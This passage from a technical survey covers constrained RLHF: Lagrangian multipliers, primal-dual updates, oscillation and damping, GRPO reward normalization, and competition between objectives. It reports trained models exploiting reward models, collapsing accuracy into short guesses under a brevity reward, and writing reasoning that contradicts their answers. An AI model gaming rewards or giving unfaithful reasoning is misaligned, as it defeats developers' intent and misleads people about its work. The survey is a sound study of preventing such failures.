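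A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating it. Dai and colleagues trained policies on r − νc with seven values of ν from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one quality at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF still did better in GPT-4's evaluations.

This seems to conflict with the result that the right fixed weight has the same optimum, but there are at least two possible explanations. The best value of ν may lie between those the researchers tried, or changing the weight during training may help PPO find a better policy in a limited number of steps. Either way, the comparison doesn't show that Safe RLHF reached a policy that no weighted sum could produce.

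Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, write the problem with the KL penalty included in the objective. For a multiplier λ and a KL coefficient β, the best policy is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β)

This is again the reference policy multiplied by an exponential of weighted scores. Unlike in the least-KL problem, the algorithm learns only the weight on the cost. The developer still chooses β, which determines how strongly training favors helpfulness, whereas μ-PPO and ξ-PPO learn a weight for every constrained reward.

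Du and colleagues also point out that a method by Wachi and colleagues, which does not learn the multiplier, needs the optimal value in advance. The method's theoretical error bound depends on how far the developer's value is from the optimal one, and that gap can be arbitrarily large.

Later work changes the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes Safe RLHF for giving no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy its bound, and replaces the bound on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of only its mean.

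### The same problem in image generation

The least-KL problem is not specific to text. In *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning*, Khalafi, Hounie and colleagues (2025) apply it to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. They minimize the divergence from the pretrained model subject to a floor on each reward, as in μ-PPO, and obtain the same solution, which is the pretrained distribution multiplied by exp(Σ λᵢrᵢ) and renormalized. The theorem assumes that some model can exceed every floor. Since the divergence between two distributions of finished images is hard to compute, they use the divergence between the two complete denoising processes.

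Khalafi and colleagues fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.5, a text-to-image model, with rewards that have very different scales. On the pretrained model's images, the standard deviation is 3.54 for MPS and 0.0057 for HPS, both of which are models of human preferences. The researchers therefore measure each reward in standard deviations from the pretrained model's average. A floor of 0.5 then requires an average at least half a standard deviation above the pretrained model's.

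In one experiment, an image generator was trained on several reward models of image quality and human preference, with a floor of 0.5 for each reward. With equal fixed weights instead of floors, the generator overfitted to one reward and neglected HPS, which was harder to improve. With the floors, all the rewards improved by the required amount, and the generator stayed closer to the pretrained model.

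Image reward models often give high scores to strong colors and sharp, high-contrast textures, which leads to a known form of overoptimization. In another experiment, Khalafi and colleagues addressed this by adding two rewards that penalize saturation and local contrast. With equal weights, the generator improved on the penalties while its MPS score fell. With floors of 0.5 for MPS and saturation and 0.25 for contrast, it came close to meeting all three requirements. The saturation and contrast floors limit two visible symptoms of raising MPS too far, but MPS itself has no upper limit. Moskovitz and colleagues, by contrast, use constraints to keep rewards from passing their proxy points. Limiting symptoms works only when they are already known and measurable.

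Both experiments compare the constraints against untuned equal weights. They show that floors avoid a bad mixture without a search over weights, but not that floors outperform the best fixed weights, which in theory would give the same result. The reported scores also come from the same reward models that Khalafi and colleagues used for training, so the experiments do not test whether people would prefer the images.

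Khalafi and colleagues point out that the multipliers are useful after training because each one measures how much divergence a slightly stricter floor would add. In the two-reward example, the multiplier is 1.39, so raising the floor on reward 1 from 0.80 to 0.81 would add about 0.014 to the divergence. If one reward has a much larger multiplier than the others, a developer might relax its floor first.

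In the runs with MPS, the divergence rose from 0.177 to 0.296 and then 0.332 as the floors increased from 0.25 to 0.5 and 1.0. With PickScore, another preference model, in place of MPS, it fell from 0.136 to 0.109 and then rose to 0.293. The true minimum divergence can't fall when the floors become stricter, because any model that meets the stricter floors also meets the looser ones. The drop to 0.109 therefore means that either the measurements are noisy or at least one of these runs did not reach the solution the formula describes.

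## Learning the reward weights during training

For any reachable set of targets, some set of reward weights gives the right policy, but nobody knows those weights beforehand. Constrained RLHF finds them during training with a primal-dual method, which updates both the policy (the primal variable) and the reward weights, or multipliers (the dual variables).

Both updates come from one function, the Lagrangian:

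L(π, λ) = v₀(π) + Σ λᵢ(vᵢ(π) − θᵢ)

Here v₀ is the value of the main objective (the negative KL divergence in μ-PPO and ξ-PPO), vᵢ is the average of reward i, and θᵢ is its target. Training changes the policy to increase L and the multipliers to decrease it. When reward i is below its target, the bracket is negative, so a larger λᵢ makes L smaller. The multiplier keeps growing until raising reward i adds more to L than the resulting drop in the main objective takes away. When the reward is above its target, the multiplier falls, stopping at zero if the target is a floor but possibly becoming negative if the target is exact.

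With the multipliers fixed, the policy update is ordinary reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of rewards. The targets enter the objective only through −Σ λᵢθᵢ, which doesn't depend on the policy, so the update maximizes v₀ + Σ λᵢvᵢ.

### One round of training

Moskovitz and colleagues train for 128,000 steps in 100 rounds. A round goes as follows:

1. The policy generates replies to a random batch of conversation snippets.
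2. METEOR and the intent classifier score the replies, and the program computes the KL reward for every token.
3. Three value functions (for METEOR, intent and KL) predict how much of each reward is still to come. Comparing the predictions with what followed gives each token three advantages, which estimate how much better or worse than expected each reward turned out.
4. The program mixes the advantages using the current multipliers: A = A₀ + Σ λᵢAᵢ.
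5. PPO's clipped update makes tokens with a positive mixed advantage more likely.
6. Each multiplier moves in proportion to its gap: λᵢ ← λᵢ + η(θᵢ − vᵢ), where η is a step size.

The program goes through each round's data five times in batches and repeats steps 4 to 6 for every batch. With 1,280 steps of data and batches of 64, that makes 100 updates per round.

With a separate value function for each reward, the predictions stay usable when a multiplier changes, because only the weights used to combine them change. A single value function for the weighted sum would be out of date after every such change. In either case, the combined reward shifts during training, so the policy's task keeps changing slightly.

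### Following one multiplier

Suppose intent has an exact target of 0.48, its multiplier starts at 0.20, and the step size is 2. The averages in the table are invented but show a typical pattern.

| Update | Average intent | Gap to target | Change in multiplier | New multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.08 | +0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.04 | +0.08 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
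| 4 | 0.53 | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.56 | −0.08 | −0.16 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.57 | −0.09 | −0.18 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 0.54 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| 8 | 0.49 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.14 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.03 | +0.06 | −0.08 |

The multiplier is at its highest just as intent reaches the target, because it adds up past gaps and every gap until then was positive. Intent therefore overshoots. By update 9 intent is below the target again, but the multiplier is still negative and keeps pushing intent down. With a floor of zero, the multiplier would have stayed at zero from update 6 until intent fell below 0.48.

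The step size suits only one choice of units. If the program reported METEOR on a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, the gaps for METEOR and every change in its multiplier would be 100 times larger.

### Bounds, momentum and observed returns

Moskovitz and colleagues made three changes to this basic loop after finding that noise and the shifting reward made the multipliers unstable. For floors, they pass each multiplier through the sigmoid function σ, which keeps the weight between 0 and 1, and give the main objective whatever is left:

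A = (N − Σ σ(λᵢ))A₀ + Σ σ(λᵢ)Aᵢ

The KL term's weight is N, the number of constrained rewards, minus the sum of the reward weights. With two rewards weighted at 0.9 and 0.3, the KL term gets 0.8. For exact targets, the method uses tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1 and so allows negative weights. Because the weights are bounded, a few noisy batches can't make one reward's weight grow without limit.

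The bound also rules out some solutions. In the earlier example with floors of 0.8 and 0.6, the solution required a weight on reward 1 that was 1.39 times the weight on the KL term, and no weight on reward 2. Under the sigmoid formula, when reward 2 has no weight, the KL term has a weight of at least 1 and reward 1 has a weight of at most 1, so the average of reward 1 would stop at about 0.73, short of its floor of 0.8. Doubling the scale of reward 1 would fix this by halving the required multiplier. The policies in the dialogue experiment approximately reached their targets, so the bound can't have been a serious obstacle there.

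The sigmoid also slows learning when a weight is close to its bound. The paper's pseudocode updates the multipliers by gradient descent on (vᵢ − θᵢ)σ(λᵢ), so each step is multiplied by the sigmoid's slope, σ(1 − σ). This slope is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 and about 0.01 when the weight is 0.99. For the same gap between vᵢ and θᵢ, the multiplier's step is therefore about 25 times smaller at 0.99 than at 0.5.

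Momentum is harmful when learning the reward weights. Optimizers with momentum add a fraction of the previous step to the current one, which smooths out noise but also lets old gaps between a reward and its target keep affecting the weight. At the common setting of 0.9, a gap from ten updates ago still contributes about 35 percent of its original step. Moskovitz and colleagues found that high momentum made the weights "sticky", staying high after a reward had reached its target or low after it had dropped. The researchers set momentum to 0.1, which makes the effect of old gaps vanish almost immediately.

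The last change is in how the program measures the gap. Early in training, the value functions predict badly. If one predicts an average intent of 0.55 when the true figure is 0.40, the multiplier falls even though the reward is below its target. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore replaced the predictions in step 6 with the rewards that the policy went on to collect in each reply. If they added these up without discounting, as their description suggests, the change also removes a mismatch caused by discounting. At the paper's discount of 0.99 per token, a policy with an average intent of 0.48 has a value of only 0.39 at the start of a 20-token reply, so even a correct value estimate would show a shortfall.

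### The KL coefficient is already a multiplier

In ordinary PPO, the adaptive KL coefficient τ already acts like a multiplier. Its update rule, which Ziegler and colleagues introduced in 2019, is:

e = (KL − limit)/limit, clipped to the range −0.2 to 0.2

τ ← τ(1 + ηe)

In the dialogue experiment, τ starts at 0.2 and the divergence limit is 0.5. With an illustrative η of 0.1, a divergence of 0.55 gives e = 0.1 and raises τ to 0.202. A divergence of 1.0 gives e = 1, which clipping reduces to 0.2, so τ rises only to 0.204.

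Moskovitz and colleagues point out that KL − limit is the gradient for a multiplier on a KL ceiling. Dividing this difference by the limit makes the step independent of the limit's size, and clipping bounds the step. Updating τ by multiplication keeps it positive, as a ceiling requires.

### Why the final policy can miss its targets

The theory behind the loop describes a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there. Every average reward is a linear function of that measure, so the problem is convex. Under basic assumptions, if training takes simultaneous gradient steps on the policy and multipliers, the average of all the policies and multipliers it passes through converges. This guarantee is weaker than developers would like, because the last policy may not be close to the solution.

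Neural networks weaken the guarantee further, because L isn't concave in their parameters. Moskovitz and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Ding and colleagues in which the average shortfall in the objective shrinks like 1/√K after K iterations. The average constraint violation shrinks more slowly, like 1/K^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many iterations.

A policy that alternates between average intent scores of 0.38 and 0.58 averages 0.48 over the run, but a developer who stops training gets a policy that scores either 0.38 or 0.58. To average 0.48 in use, the developer would have to keep old checkpoints and pick one at random for each conversation.

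A game with two variables shows why the oscillation occurs. Let x be the policy's distance from the solution and y the multiplier's, with L = xy. The policy step is x ← x + αy and the multiplier step is y ← y − αx. The point (x, y) circles the solution at (0, 0), and each step multiplies the point's distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance grows by 64 percent in 100 steps.

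Moskovitz and colleagues show an All-PPO run that behaves like this. The bounded intent multiplier swings from close to 1 to strongly negative values, and the average rewards swing with it. (They list a sigmoid bound for All-PPO but plot this run on the tanh scale, so it isn't clear which they used.) Most published training curves average several runs, which can hide the swings.

They report that the problem is worst for targets in the middle of a reward's range, where proxy points tend to lie. A likely reason is that a target near the top of the range only requires a steady push upward. Without a KL term, as in All-PPO, an intermediate target requires the weights to cancel exactly, and even a slight imbalance pushes the reward toward one end of its range. With a KL objective, the best policy changes gradually with the weights, which may be part of why μ-PPO and ξ-PPO trained more stably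 than All-PPO.

### Damping the oscillation

Engineers know this behavior from control systems. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the standard multiplier update is integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors. They add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the error is changing. In the intent example, the derivative term would have reduced the weight while intent was still approaching 0.48, because the gap was shrinking. The proportional term would have added less and less weight as intent rose toward 0.48, then reduced the weight as soon as intent passed it. Their method set a new state of the art on Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. They also describe a way to make tuning independent of the units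 of the reward and the cost.

Optimistic updates make a similar correction by extrapolating from the last two gradients, replacing the current gap gₜ with 2gₜ − gₜ₋₁. In the intent example, the gaps at the first two updates are 0.08 and 0.04, so the corrected gap at update 2 is zero and the multiplier stops rising. At update 3 the corrected gap is −0.04, and the multiplier begins to fall before intent has overshot. Over many updates the corrections add up to a term proportional to the current gap, so for an unbounded multiplier this method is equivalent to proportional control. In the two-number game with α = 0.1, 100 optimistic steps shrink the distance to about 60 percent of its starting value, while 100 plain steps increase it by 64 percent.

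*ReLOAD* (2023), an earlier paper led by Moskovitz, applies optimistic updates to constrained reinforcement learning. It proves that the last policy and multipliers converge to the solution for step sizes between 0 and 1/2. However, the proof covers updates to the occupancy measure, which nobody can make directly on a language model. The paper also reports that training with the multipliers fixed at their optimal values did worse. Several policies can be equally good under those fixed weights, but only some satisfy the constraints.

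*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives convergence rates for two remedies. One adds regularization to both the policy and the multiplier updates, and its policies approach an optimal one at a sublinear rate. The other uses optimistic updates and converges at a linear rate, which means the error shrinks by at least a fixed proportion per step.

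In February 2026, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, extended this kind of result to RLHF. Their problem is to maximize a weighted sum of some rewards minus a KL penalty, with floors on the others. Each iteration makes a provisional update of the policy and the multipliers, then uses these predictions to make the actual update. They prove that the distance to the solution, measured by the KL divergence for the policy and the squared error for the multipliers, falls geometrically. The proof makes three assumptions:

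- Some policy exceeds every floor by a positive margin.
- All rewards lie within a fixed range.
- The reference policy gives every allowed response at least some minimum probability.

The margin assumption excludes exact targets. An exact target amounts to a floor and a ceiling at the same value, and no policy can be both above the floor and below the ceiling. The theorem could therefore apply to constraints like those of μ-PPO, but not to those of ξ-PPO.

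The geometric result also requires exact updates of the whole distribution over responses. For a parameterized policy, such as a neural network, Li and colleagues prove only that training approaches a neighborhood of the solution. The size of this neighborhood depends on the error in each update and on the minimum probability of a response. That probability is extremely small for long responses, so the neighborhood may be too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

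In a small example, one prompt has two possible responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and the policy may choose the first at most 30 percent of the time. The reference policy already chooses it 30 percent of the time, so the reference policy is the best policy. The corresponding multiplier is 1, which makes the two responses equally attractive. With the same step sizes, the standard method oscillates indefinitely, while the optimistic method converges.

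Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They applied the optimistic correction only to the multiplier and left the policy update to a PPO-style algorithm. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored better on both models, while the standard version became less safe. However, they chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, and they evaluated both versions with the same reward and cost models used in training. The test shows that optimism makes the loop more robust to a bad step size, but not that it outperforms a well-tuned standard loop.

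Developers can also avoid the oscillation by not updating the policy and the multipliers at the same time. Li and colleagues describe "multi-shot" methods, which train the policy nearly to its optimum for each setting of the multipliers and therefore take a lot of computation. "One-shot" methods calculate the best multipliers from the formula for the ideal policy (the reference policy multiplied by an exponential of the weighted rewards), then train the policy once. They depend on the trained policy getting close to the ideal one. Du and colleagues still alternate between updating the policy and the multipliers, but they replace reinforcement learning with a DPO-type loss that fits the policy directly to cost preference pairs for each multiplier value. Their method needs two trained models, while Safe RLHF needs three.

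### The order of operations in GRPO

GRPO has no value functions, so the loop must get its advantages another way. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows that the obvious method, adding the rewards weighted by the current multipliers and then normalizing the total within each group of responses, distorts the multipliers' effect.

Let σⱼ be the standard deviation of reward j within a group and σ_S that of the weighted sum. Normalizing the sum is the same as normalizing each reward separately and then giving reward j a weight of

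λⱼσⱼ/σ_S

The effective weight of each reward thus depends only partly on its multiplier λⱼ. It also depends on how much each reward varies in that group. Because σ_S depends on every multiplier, changing one multiplier changes the effective weights of all the rewards. Girgis and colleagues instead normalize each reward before adding them together, which makes the effective weight exactly λⱼ.

Suppose that within a group, the main reward has a standard deviation of 2, the constrained reward has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the two are uncorrelated.

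| Chosen weights (main, constrained) | Effective weights, adding first | Effective weights, normalizing first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.15 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.8 | 0.86, 0.51 | 0.2, 0.8 |

When the constrained reward is below its target and its multiplier rises to 0.8, the main reward still has more influence on the policy. Conversely, if all the responses in a group have the same main reward, σ_S equals λⱼσⱼ for the constrained reward, so its effective weight is 1 even if its multiplier is 0.01.

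Both distortions seem to appear in the experiments. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while entering lava and letting its battery run low in at most 1 percent of cases each. When the program added the rewards before normalizing them, both violation rates fell almost to zero early on and stayed there despite small multipliers, and the agent reached the goal less reliably. In a related test with fixed weights, a lava weight of just 0.01 kept the agent almost entirely off the lava. The agent earns a reward only on reaching the goal, so many early groups probably contained no successes, and only the penalties varied. When the program normalized each reward separately, the violation rates rose toward the permitted 1 percent, and training was more stable over five random seeds.

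The other distortion appears in a driving benchmark, where a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model plans a car's path. Girgis and colleagues required 99 percent compliance with each of three rules, including staying on the drivable area. When the rewards were added before normalization, the multiplier for that rule rose nearly to its maximum, but compliance stayed below the target while the model kept improving its progress along the route. When the rewards were normalized separately, compliance rose within about 1,000 steps. On the test scenes from real drives, compliance reached 92.8 percent with separate normalization and 88.7 percent with adding first, so neither method met the 99 percent requirement there.

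They also trained Qwen2.5 models on grade-school math problems, with short answers as the main objective and minimum levels set for correctness and formatting. At 7 billion parameters, normalizing each reward separately gave 88.7 percent correct answers, compared with 73.1 percent when the rewards were added before normalizing, but the responses were about twice as long. PPO with Lagrange multipliers, which doesn't use group normalization, reached 89.1 percent at this size but only 64.2 percent at 3 billion parameters, where GRPO with separate normalization reached 80.2 percent.

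Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that separate normalization changes the optimization problem. If one response in a group of eight breaks a rule, its normalized score is −2.65, but if four break it, each gets −1. Each violation therefore counts for more when violations are rare. The multiplier update still uses the actual violation rate, so the target keeps its meaning, but the trained policy may not solve the original Lagrangian problem.

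Girgis and colleagues also bound their multipliers differently from Moskovitz and colleagues. They use a softmax, which makes all the weights, including the main objective's, positive and sum to 1. The weights can still be in any ratio, so one constraint can dominate the update if necessary. But a softmax can't produce the negative weights that exact targets sometimes need.

### Faithful GRPO

*Faithful GRPO* (Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues, April 2026) used the same design for models that answer questions about images. Ordinary GRPO with a reward for correct, well-formatted answers raised accuracy from 57.7 to 65.1 percent over 1,000 steps, but the share of responses whose written reasoning contradicted the final answer rose from 7.4 to 26.1 percent. In one example, the model reasoned that the answer was a lamp and then answered "box".

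The researchers kept the original reward as the main objective and set floors for three others. A language model judges whether the reasoning supports the answer (floor 0.95), a vision-language model judges whether each sentence describes the image accurately (floor 0.95), and a geometric measure compares the regions the model points to with the annotated ones (floor 0.7). Each floor has a multiplier that starts at 1, changes by 0.05 times the gap between the reward and its floor, and stays between 0 and 5. The program normalizes all four rewards separately before mixing them.

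The two judged averages include only responses with correct answers. Otherwise a policy could meet both floors by giving wrong answers with coherent arguments and accurate illustrations.

The table gives the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on seven spatial reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning contradicts answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, original reward only | 65.2 | 26.1 |
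| GRPO, consistency and region rewards added before normalization | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Separate normalization, multipliers fixed at 1 | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| Separate normalization, multipliers updated | 67.2 | 1.7 |

The share of visual statements judged accurate also rose, from 72.7 percent with ordinary GRPO to 86.0 percent with the full method. The evaluation used a different judge from training, GPT-5.4, so the gains don't come only from fitting the training judge. A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy improved too, from 61.3 to 62.4 percent.

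Fixed weights gave more than half of the gain in accuracy and slightly fewer contradictions than updated weights. Updating the multipliers added 0.8 points of accuracy. Kancheti and colleagues call separate normalization the main driver of the improvement, but their explanation for its benefit is only partly right. They say that it rescues a reward on which every response in a group has the same score, but subtracting the group's mean reduces that reward to zero whether the rewards are normalized before or after they are combined.

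The small difference between fixed and updated weights may also reflect the settings. A gap of 0.1 changes a multiplier by only 0.005 per update, so at that gap a multiplier takes 200 updates to go from 1 to 2. If weights of 1 were already close to adequate, the multipliers needed little adjustment, and the experiment gives little evidence of how well the loop would recover from a poor starting point.

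## Experimental results for constrained training

Moskovitz and colleagues compared five of their six objectives in the dialogue setting, where GPT-2 learns from METEOR and intent rewards. The trusted evaluation in this setting is an average of six other metrics. They ran each method for 128,000 steps with five random seeds. They left out PPO without a KL limit, which they had already used on one reward at a time to find the targets.

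### The dialogue comparison

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO scored highest, and ξ-PPO was slightly ahead at the end of training. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of scores, but the gap can't be large. Its plot of final scores for PPO and ξ-PPO has an axis from 0.64 to 0.72, so the two differ by at most about 0.08. A gain of this size says little about how the replies would read to a person, since an incoherent sample reply could outscore a sensible one.

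PPO and PPO-SAT both need weights for the reward models, and poorly chosen weights would have made the constrained methods look better by comparison. Moskovitz and colleagues therefore gave PPO and PPO-SAT ten preliminary runs each and kept the best weights, since they had also used ten runs to find the constrained methods' targets. Including one final run, each approach took about 1.4 million training steps.

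ξ-PPO ended close to both targets. μ-PPO reached both floors, but its intent reward kept rising past 0.48, which a floor allows. Moskovitz and colleagues suggest that this overshoot may be why μ-PPO finished behind ξ-PPO. That explanation fits the idea of a proxy point. However, the two methods also bound their multipliers differently, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

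All-PPO did worse than μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, even though all three had the same targets. It kept both rewards below their proxy points, but the researchers believe that its oscillating multipliers hurt its performance. The way a developer writes the constraint therefore matters as well as the targets.

Moskovitz and colleagues conjecture that μ-PPO and ξ-PPO did well because they learned the reward weights together with the policy. However, unlike the other methods, these two also minimize the KL divergence. PPO-SAT, which aimed at the same targets with fixed weights, is at a further disadvantage because it penalizes variation among individual scores. The comparison doesn't include a run that minimizes KL with well-chosen fixed reward weights, which would show how much learning the weights contributes.

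The researchers used the same score to set the targets and to rank the methods. They presumably chose PPO's weights by this score too, so the comparison isn't unfair to PPO. However, they didn't evaluate any policy on a measure independent of its training setup.

### Training for three times as long

Moskovitz and colleagues tested whether learned weights depend less on the length of training than fixed weights do. Using the settings they had chosen for 128,000 steps, they trained PPO and ξ-PPO for 384,000 steps, with three seeds each. ξ-PPO's evaluation score was more stable than PPO's.

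This is the clearest evidence in the paper for the constrained approach, because it tests whether the method holds the rewards in place however long training lasts, as it should by design. A developer who knows that PPO's weights suit 128,000 steps can stop there. Learned weights help when nobody knows the right length beforehand, or when a run has to continue for some other reason. The curves average three runs, so they could look smooth even if the individual runs oscillated.

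All of this evidence comes from one small model, one dataset and two rewards. Both the rewards and the evaluation used automatic metrics, and no person rated the replies. Moskovitz and colleagues call for tests in more domains and with more than two rewards.

### A ceiling on one learned reward model

Later studies mostly used constrained training as a baseline for their own methods, and some tested caps on rewards while others tested floors. A cap limits a reward that training might otherwise overoptimize, which is the purpose of the targets in the dialogue experiment. A floor sets a minimum for one quality while training raises another without limit, as in *Safe RLHF*. Such a floor does nothing to prevent overoptimization of either reward, so its failure is little evidence about caps.

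Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a cap on reward as a baseline in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained Alpaca-7B and used a gold reward model in place of human judges. The gold model was based on Llama 3 8B and trained on 57,000 preference pairs. The researchers used it to relabel 30,000 examples, then trained reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters on those labels. For the cap, they found the proxy point by experiment and constrained the reward to stay below it. The other baselines were PPO with and without a KL penalty and two ensemble methods that combine four reward models.

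The constraint held the reward model's score near its ceiling, but the gold reward kept changing. Dai and colleagues conclude that this score may not be enough to set a threshold for overoptimization. They also report that the multiplier made training less stable. They show the training results mainly as curves, so the size of the change is hard to state.

This failure is stronger evidence against the method than against the chosen target. Many policies have the same average score, so a policy can replace good responses with ones that exploit the reward model without changing its average. A lower ceiling would not prevent this. If training maximized the reward under the ceiling, as the description suggests, then nothing favored one policy over another once the reward reached the ceiling. All-PPO has the same weakness. ξ-PPO, however, has a unique solution, the policy with the least KL divergence,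 so its true quality should stop changing when it reaches that solution. The quality at that point may still be poor, but this experiment doesn't test it. Because the experiment used only one reward model, it also doesn't test how to balance several.

Dai and colleagues propose to limit the kind of response instead of the score. Their method, behavior-supported policy optimization (BSPO), starts from the idea that a reward model is unreliable on text unlike its training data. They keep the reward model's original next-token output alongside its score and train that output to predict the text in the preference dataset. Call the predicted probability of token a after text s β(a|s). A token is supported if β(a|s) is above zero. (A neural network never outputs exactly zero, so in practice this needs a small cutoff.)

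The change to PPO is in how the algorithm values each token:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (expected value of what follows), if β(a|s) > 0

Q(s, a) = Q_min, otherwise

Here γ is the discount factor and Q_min is the lowest value any policy could receive. An unsupported token is therefore given the lowest possible value, whatever score the reward model would give the finished response. If a policy uses only supported tokens, their values are the same as in ordinary training. Dai and colleagues prove that the idealized algorithm steadily improves the policy until it reaches the best one that uses only supported tokens.

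The BSPO experiments support the premise that the reward model is less reliable on responses with unsupported tokens. When every token in a response was supported, the reward model and the gold model agreed on whether the response beat the initial policy's in 75.91 percent of comparisons. For responses with unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.10 percent, not far above chance. Unsupported tokens became much more common as the ordinary methods overoptimized, but stayed rare under BSPO.

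BSPO raised both the reward and the gold reward throughout training with all three reward models, and it reached the highest gold reward. It also stayed reliable at KL divergences where policies trained with a KL penalty had already begun to decline. Distance from the reference policy is therefore only a rough indicator of overoptimization, because a policy can move far from the reference and still write text that the reward model can score accurately.

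The method assumes a well-trained reward model, since a mistake the model learned from its own data would remain inside the supported region. It may also fail on prompts unlike those in the preference data, because these may have no well-supported responses. Dai and colleagues leave the use of several reward models to future work.

### When training on several objectives lowers one of them

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) studied competition between rewards and compared nine existing ways of combining objectives, including fixed weights and a Lagrangian method. The Lagrangian method follows Mahdavi and colleagues (2013), who optimized one objective and set bounds on the others. It therefore belongs with methods that maximize one reward while setting minimums for the others.

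In the researchers' main test, models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters solved problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Most runs used REINFORCE++, a policy-gradient algorithm, without clipping, and the researchers repeated the MATH-500 experiments with GRPO. They counted interference in a run if one objective improved while another fell from its peak by more than both 15 percent of its range and a noise allowance.

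By this definition, 19 of 30 REINFORCE++ runs showed interference, and accuracy was always the objective that fell. Eighteen of those 19 runs used one of the two Qwen2.5 models. With GRPO, 21 of 30 runs showed interference, again almost all on Qwen2.5. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the Lagrangian method and most others improved all three objectives, but fixed weights caused interference.

The length of the reinforcement learning run explains only part of the decline. When Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on accuracy alone, it finished at 0.535, or 0.059 below its peak. With all three objectives and fixed weights, it finished at 0.359, or 0.141 below its peak.

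The Lagrangian method did comparatively well on this model. Its final accuracy of about 0.44 was among the highest of all the methods, though at least 0.10 below its own peak. Its responses were three to four times as long as those from COVER, the method that Lu and Jiang propose, so its balance of accuracy and length was different rather than clearly better. Whether the lost accuracy counts as a failure depends on the bounds, which the main text doesn't report. If the final accuracy satisfied its bound, or if accuracy was the maximized objective and the other bounds required the loss, the method worked as intended. If a policy with higher accuracy also met the bounds, the learning procedure failed to find it. The comparison also uses single runs, so it gives little evidence for or against constraints.

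Lu and Jiang's analysis does help to explain what a changing weight can achieve. Suppose a small update multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηs) and renormalizes, where s is the combined score and η is the step size. For small η, the probability p(y) becomes approximately p(y)(1 + η(s(y) − E[s])). The average of reward m therefore changes by approximately

η · Cov(r_m, s)

averaged over prompts. A reward rises if responses with high combined scores also tend to score well on it, and falls if they tend to score badly. When s is a weighted sum, the covariance is Σ λⱼCov(r_m, rⱼ).

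For example, suppose that 30 percent of responses to a prompt are correct, 60 percent are short and 5 percent are both. The variance of correctness is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and its covariance with brevity is 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.13. With both weights at 1, the total is 0.21 − 0.13 = 0.08, so accuracy rises. If the weight on brevity doubles, the total is 0.21 − 0.26 = −0.05, and accuracy falls even though correctness still has a positive weight.

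A multiplier can correct this by raising the weight on correctness, but only if correctness varies between responses. If the policy almost never answers a prompt correctly, the variance is close to zero and even a large weight has little effect. A multiplier that responds late may therefore be unable to restore correctness.

An ordinary multiplier responds to the level of a reward. COVER tries to respond earlier, based on whether the current update is likely to improve the reward. It tracks a moving average of the covariance between each reward and the update that training actually applies. It raises the reward's weight while this average is below a target, and never lowers the weight.

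In three-seed tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base with a covariance target of 0.40, COVER raised final accuracy from 0.358 to 0.435 and reduced the drop from peak accuracy from 0.149 to 0.101, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. With a target of 0.15, COVER did no better than fixed weights. At targets of 0.20 and above, the covariance never reached the target, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step. In that range, COVER works more like a schedule that keeps favoring accuracy than a controller that responds to problems. The developer also still has to tune the target.

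The covariance also failed to predict some declines. On MATH-500, fewer than 1 percent of prompts had a negative covariance for accuracy, but accuracy still fell from about 0.50 to 0.36. The formula describes one small, idealized update, and its errors can add up over hundreds of real updates. On XSum, a news summarization dataset, training with fixed weights shortened summaries from 44 tokens to about 4, and they lost most of their content. COVER did not prevent or reverse this.

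### An easy reward that crowds out a hard one

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more severe form of competition between rewards. Suppose a developer wants correct answers and adds a reward for short ones. The model can always give a short answer but often can't solve the problem, so training shifts it toward bare guesses, and the combined reward rises while accuracy collapses. This can happen even if both rewards measure exactly what they are supposed to, so it differs from the overoptimization of a flawed reward model.

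The theory covers one prompt, two rewards that are each 0 or 1, and three possible behaviors. The table gives the chance of each outcome.

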